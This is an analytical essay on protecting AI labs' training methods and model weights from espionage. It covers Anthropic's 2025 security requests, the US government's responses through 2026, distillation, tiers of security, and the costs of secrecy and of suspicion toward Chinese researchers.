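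China's history of espionage makes Amodei's suspicion reasonable. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, describes insiders as the most damaging route for espionage. It cites attempts to steal trade secrets from General Electric and Coca-Cola, and a 2019 newspaper report that 600 recruits of China's Thousand Talents Program worked for US companies. This is good evidence of China's general conduct, and AI is an obvious next target.

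Lohn, however, argues that until recently China had limited reasons to steal AI, because its companies compete more on cheap, widely available models than on having the most capable one. That argument applies better to stealing a rival's best weights than to stealing its methods, because a lab that sells cheap models would want a cheaper way to train them.

A theft of a few lines would be very hard to detect. A spy with legitimate access can read a method at work and remember it, which leaves no unusual download in the company's records and nothing missing. If a rival's models then improve, outsiders couldn't tell whether the rival stole the method or discovered it independently. A company that suspects a theft may also keep quiet to avoid explaining the secret to a jury at trial.

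A little probability shows how much we can learn from the lack of public cases. Let p be the probability we would give to a theft before looking at the news, and d the chance that a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft becomes

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

Suppose p is 50%. If nine in ten thefts become known, silence lowers it to about 9%. If only one in ten does, silence lowers it only to 47%. For short methods d is probably low, so silence does little to reassure us. It is somewhat more reassuring about model weights, because a thief has to move a very large file. But silence never raises the probability above p, whatever the value of d, so it can't be evidence that a theft happened, however well spies hide their work.

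Observers have misjudged Chinese hacking in this way before. Tromblay writes that the security firm FireEye counted 60 break-ins by Chinese-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016, after Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had agreed not to support commercial hacking. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at the time that the hackers might simply have become stealthier. In 2021 the United States charged people linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign that had run from 2011 to 2018, throughout the apparent lull.

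## Should the government protect the labs' secrets, and what has it done?

A government can do a lot to protect files from spies, but much less to stop employees from repeating ideas. Amodei's remark was about ideas, while most of the help Anthropic requested in March 2025 was better suited to protecting files. By late 2026, the US government was paying more attention to distillation than to the theft of files or ideas.

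### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic listed eight lab-security measures in its submission to the White House. The table sorts them by whether they would also protect a method short enough to memorise. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards.

| Measure | Would it protect a file of weights? | Would it protect a memorised method? |
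|---|---|---|
| Channels for sharing threat intelligence with the labs | Yes | Yes, if the warning is about a recruiter or an employee |
| Joint monitoring of rivals' AI abilities with US and allied intelligence agencies | Indirectly | Indirectly, by showing that a rival has the method |
| Making rivals' AI development a top intelligence priority | Indirectly | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| Faster security clearances for industry staff | Partly | Partly, because a clearance involves a background check |
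| NIST security standards for the computers that train and run models | Yes | Only the written copy |
| NIST standards for encrypting weights while a computer uses them | Yes | No |
| Government purchasing rules that reward better security | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
| A study of security for models that act with little supervision | Possibly | Hardly |

The intelligence measures address Amodei's worry best, because the FBI might know that a foreign service has approached an engineer even when the engineer's company doesn't. Clearances would help less than they seem to. Anthropic wanted them so that its staff could work with the agencies, and they would cover only the people who applied.

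When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. That would greatly slow the theft of the weights, but it wouldn't delay the theft of something as short as Muon's fourteen lines of code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists, who agreed that protecting methods requires elaborate compartmentalization and close attention to personnel. Only an employer can do most of that. Still, 38 of the 44 routes of attack in the RAND study come from an earlier study about model weights, so a lab that keeps hackers out of its network protects both its weights and its methods.

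### What Washington did

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed the defence and homeland security departments, among others, to help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security, much as Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic welcomed the plan's "security coordination" and wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March submission.

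On chips, Amodei's first priority at the Council, the government went against Anthropic's advice. Anthropic had asked it to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running models, but the administration had just decided to allow them. In his *Statement for the Record* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, urged against allowing sales of the more powerful H200 as well. President Trump approved those sales within a week.

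Congress took up theft soon after Amodei's remark. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2025, Representative Darrell Issa said that China owed its speed partly to intellectual property theft (The Washington Times, 2025). In June, House members introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which comes closest to what Amodei described. It defines technology theft to include taking "core algorithmic insights". The bill would have given the National Security Agency 270 days to finish a "playbook" covering insider threats, staff vetting, clearances, counterintelligence and a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a secure government facility. Congress had not passed it by January 2026.

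Congress did enact a more limited provision in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defence law, requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The agency must identify which parts of AI development would most help an adversary, and these could include training methods. But the section concentrates on cybersecurity, omits vetting and clearances, and sets no deadline. Companies don't have to follow the guidance.

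Section 1513 of the same law has more force. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it requires cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Defense Department uses, and these standards will become conditions of the relevant contracts. This resembles the purchasing rules Anthropic wanted, although Congress aimed to protect the department from risky AI rather than the labs from spies.

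In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its opening declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries". Its detailed instructions cover matters such as defending government networks, finding and patching software flaws, and letting agencies examine powerful new models before release, but none deals with a spy inside an AI company.

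Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that this was not enough, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away. Defense One noted that the White House had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific orders to protect quantum research from foreign spies, but had not set up an equivalent framework for AI.

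By autumn the main subject was distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal for NIST to advise companies on stopping it. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models, and recommended sharing more threat information and penalising the extraction.

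Officials can act against distillation by closing the accounts involved, and they can measure it by counting requests. They can do neither when someone memorises a method and takes it elsewhere, so the attention each problem receives is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Amodei's line about $100 million secrets played little visible part in the government's response. It circulated mainly in the press in March 2025, and Chhabra did not repeat it to the Senate.

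### The case for helping

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* is mostly about timing. A lab needs to guard the weights of a very powerful model only once the model exists, but its researchers invent the methods for building it years earlier. In June 2024 he predicted that without better security, the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. No such leak had become public by the end of that period in June 2026. This counts only slightly against his prediction because such theft is hard to detect.

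He also thought that keeping the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power, while export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. His figures assume that methods improve about 3.2-fold a year, so a 10x advantage would require a two-year lead and a 100x advantage a four-year lead. The actual lead looks much shorter. In November 2026 the chairmen of the two House committees warned that Americans could no longer assume they were safely six months ahead in areas such as cybersecurity. At Aschenbrenner's rate of improvement, a six-month lead is worth about 1.8 times as much computing power. He could answer that leaks shortened the lead, but Chinese engineers' own inventions and distillation would also have shortened it.

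In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, made the case to the House Intelligence Committee for a partnership between the government and the labs. The government would give labs classified warnings, help with vetting and investigations, and a quick response to break-ins. In return, the labs would meet serious standards for controlling access and monitoring their systems. Feith argued that this is needed because hostile states have capabilities and intelligence "that no private company can match".

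Chhabra's testimony suggests that Anthropic did not consider secrets the most urgent problem. He called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He estimated that the best American chip designs were about four times as capable as China's and that production was roughly a hundred times as large. His four recommendations covered chips, chipmaking tools, remote access to computing and models, and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, but not lab secrets.

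Chips are more controllable than methods because officials can block a shipment by refusing a licence, while a method can be passed on in conversation. Chip controls may therefore be the more effective policy, even if Aschenbrenner is right that methods matter more. But controlling chips and protecting secrets don't compete for much money or attention, and warning a lab about a suspected spy takes little of either.

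### Why can't rich companies protect themselves?

Anthropic was worth $183 billion in September 2025, after raising $13 billion in one funding round. It can afford guards, background checks and good security engineers, and it has a strong reason to pay for them if its secrets are as valuable as Amodei said.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a sensible way to divide the work. They describe five levels of security for methods:

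| Level | What it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | basic protection of accounts and computers |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
| 3 | criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | formal compartments, screening of new staff, monitoring for odd behaviour |
| 4 | most operations by leading state hackers | travel rules, reporting of relationships, compartments separated by encryption |
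| 5 | most top-priority operations by the strongest states | no remote work, no one in two top compartments, possibly housing on site |

The RAND team thinks companies can reach the third security level by themselves, as many defence contractors do. They may need the government's help to reach the fourth and fifth, because a company cannot grant clearances or obtain classified intelligence. The top level also takes years to build, while a 1.2x method may give a lead of only seven weeks. No lab would build that much security to protect one secret, though it might if it kept finding new ones.

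Aschenbrenner adds that a company bears the whole burden of its security but only part of the harm from a theft. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for the sake of security falls behind its American competitors, while the country benefits. This is a good argument for government involvement, but it supports compulsory standards at least as well as it supports government help. In 2025 Anthropic asked for standards and incentives but did not ask the government to make lab security compulsory.

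In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would voluntarily postpone a training run by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. By his earlier figures, six weeks is nearly the whole lead that a 1.2x method provides.

Schneider objects that the government has trouble keeping its own secrets. Aschenbrenner concedes that its record is poor but argues that only the state can imprison people for leaking. The 2026 executive order makes the problem more pressing, since agencies may receive a new model up to 30 days before the company's other trusted partners do. The order calls for protection against insiders, but each agency with access gives spies another target.

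### Who benefits from the warning?

Anthropic would gain from almost everything Amodei requested. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and a large lab can meet demanding security standards more easily than a new one can. Warnings about theft also make Anthropic's technology sound valuable to investors.

Anthropic replies that it has given up business for the same cause. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities from China and other restricted regions. Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of "near-term profit". That was a real cost, which makes it harder to believe that the warnings are only marketing. But Anthropic is still not a neutral judge, because the industry-wide restrictions Chhabra went on to request would stop competitors from picking up the customers it had turned away.

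A selfish motive doesn't make Amodei's warning false, but it is a reason to prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if he exaggerated. Sharing threat warnings clearly meets that standard, but moving research into guarded government facilities does not.

### What secrecy costs research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback to illustrate a valuable secret, but the method was public from the beginning. Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. This safety research later became a foundation of commercial chatbots. If a company had kept the method as a trade secret, safety researchers elsewhere would have lacked one of their main tools.

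Compartments also slow work inside a lab, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The RAND team expects strict separation to be especially hard for them, and its specialists disagreed about whether the strongest measures were worth the disruption. Secrecy rules can also discourage employees from reporting dangers, so the team includes whistleblower protections from the second level up.

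Aschenbrenner answers that research at 90% speed with the results kept at home is better than research at full speed with everything stolen. We can write his comparison as a formula. Let g be the yearly progress of American labs, s the share of it that security costs them, and ℓ the share of the results that leaks to China. The progress that China does not get through leaks is

g(1 − s)(1 − ℓ).

If everything leaks, this is zero, and security that stops every leak but reduces g by 10% raises it to 0.9g. If only 5% leaks, it is already 0.95g, and the same security lowers it to 0.9g. Perfect security helps only if ℓ is greater than s, and imperfect security helps only if ℓ is larger still. Aschenbrenner assumed that nearly everything would leak, but we can't determine ℓ from the public evidence. That favours measures with a small s, which help even if theft is rare.

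He also believes that secrecy eventually helps safety, because a country could slow down at a dangerous moment if it were one or two years ahead, but not if it were only one or two months ahead. But this assumes that the leader would use the time for safety, and several American companies are racing one another as well as China. Labs can reduce the conflict by publishing methods that mainly make models safer and withholding those that mainly make training cheaper, though it can be hard to tell in advance which a method will do, as with human feedback.

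### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

Efforts to catch spies can easily lead investigators to suspect people because they are Chinese. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department charged several scientists and later dropped the charges, and critics accused the program of racial profiling. At *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, a June 2026 hearing of the House select committee on China, civil rights lawyer John C. Yang recommended that investigations meet a standard of evidence and that national security work include safeguards against bias, according to a summary by Legis1.

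Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose Amodei's imagined company of a thousand people has one spy, and a screening programme flags 90% of spies and 2% of innocent employees. It will flag about twenty innocent people and probably the spy, so roughly 95% of those flagged will have done nothing wrong. If the programme treats family in China as a warning sign, most of the twenty will be of Chinese origin. Rules on foreign travel and relationships formally apply to everyone, but they restrict an engineer whose parents live in Shanghai more than most other employees.

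Anthropic's leaders have tried to distinguish the Chinese government from the Chinese people. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and Chhabra testified that the company's concern was with authoritarian government and not with "Chinese people as a community". The 2025 ban depends on the customer's ownership, not on anyone's nationality. Chhabra justified the ban by citing Chinese laws that can compel companies to cooperate with the intelligence services.

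Some of those affected were not reassured. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was that he disagreed with what he called the company's anti-China statements, though he believed most of his colleagues would disagree with them too. Chhabra acknowledged that the United States benefits enormously from Chinese researchers. Losing them raises concerns about security as well as fairness, because each one who leaves takes everything they remember with them.

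### How it looks from China

Beijing has rejected the accusations of copying, and by September 2026 the distrust had spread well beyond the government. That month a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, went viral in China. Zhang (2026) translated parts of it for ChinaTalk in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply it openly and cheaply. He wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

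Zhang found the comparison abhorrent, but reported that online comments were overwhelmingly supportive and that several Chinese outlets, including state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. A viral post is weak evidence of what most Chinese engineers think. Still, Zhang argues that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to see those researchers as driven by hostility to China.

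She thinks they are partly mistaken. She says Amodei sincerely believes that AI will bring enormous power and that democracies should therefore have it first. When she explained this to a Chinese attendee at a conference in Seoul, he found it too simple to be the real reason. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot, and miss both the conviction and the disagreements among Americans.

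Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make chips carry out a model's calculations quickly. A good kernel is the kind of short, valuable code Amodei described, and an American lab would keep it secret. Liu said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its work away. American labs can learn from what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, but they may not always be able to. The House committees noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.
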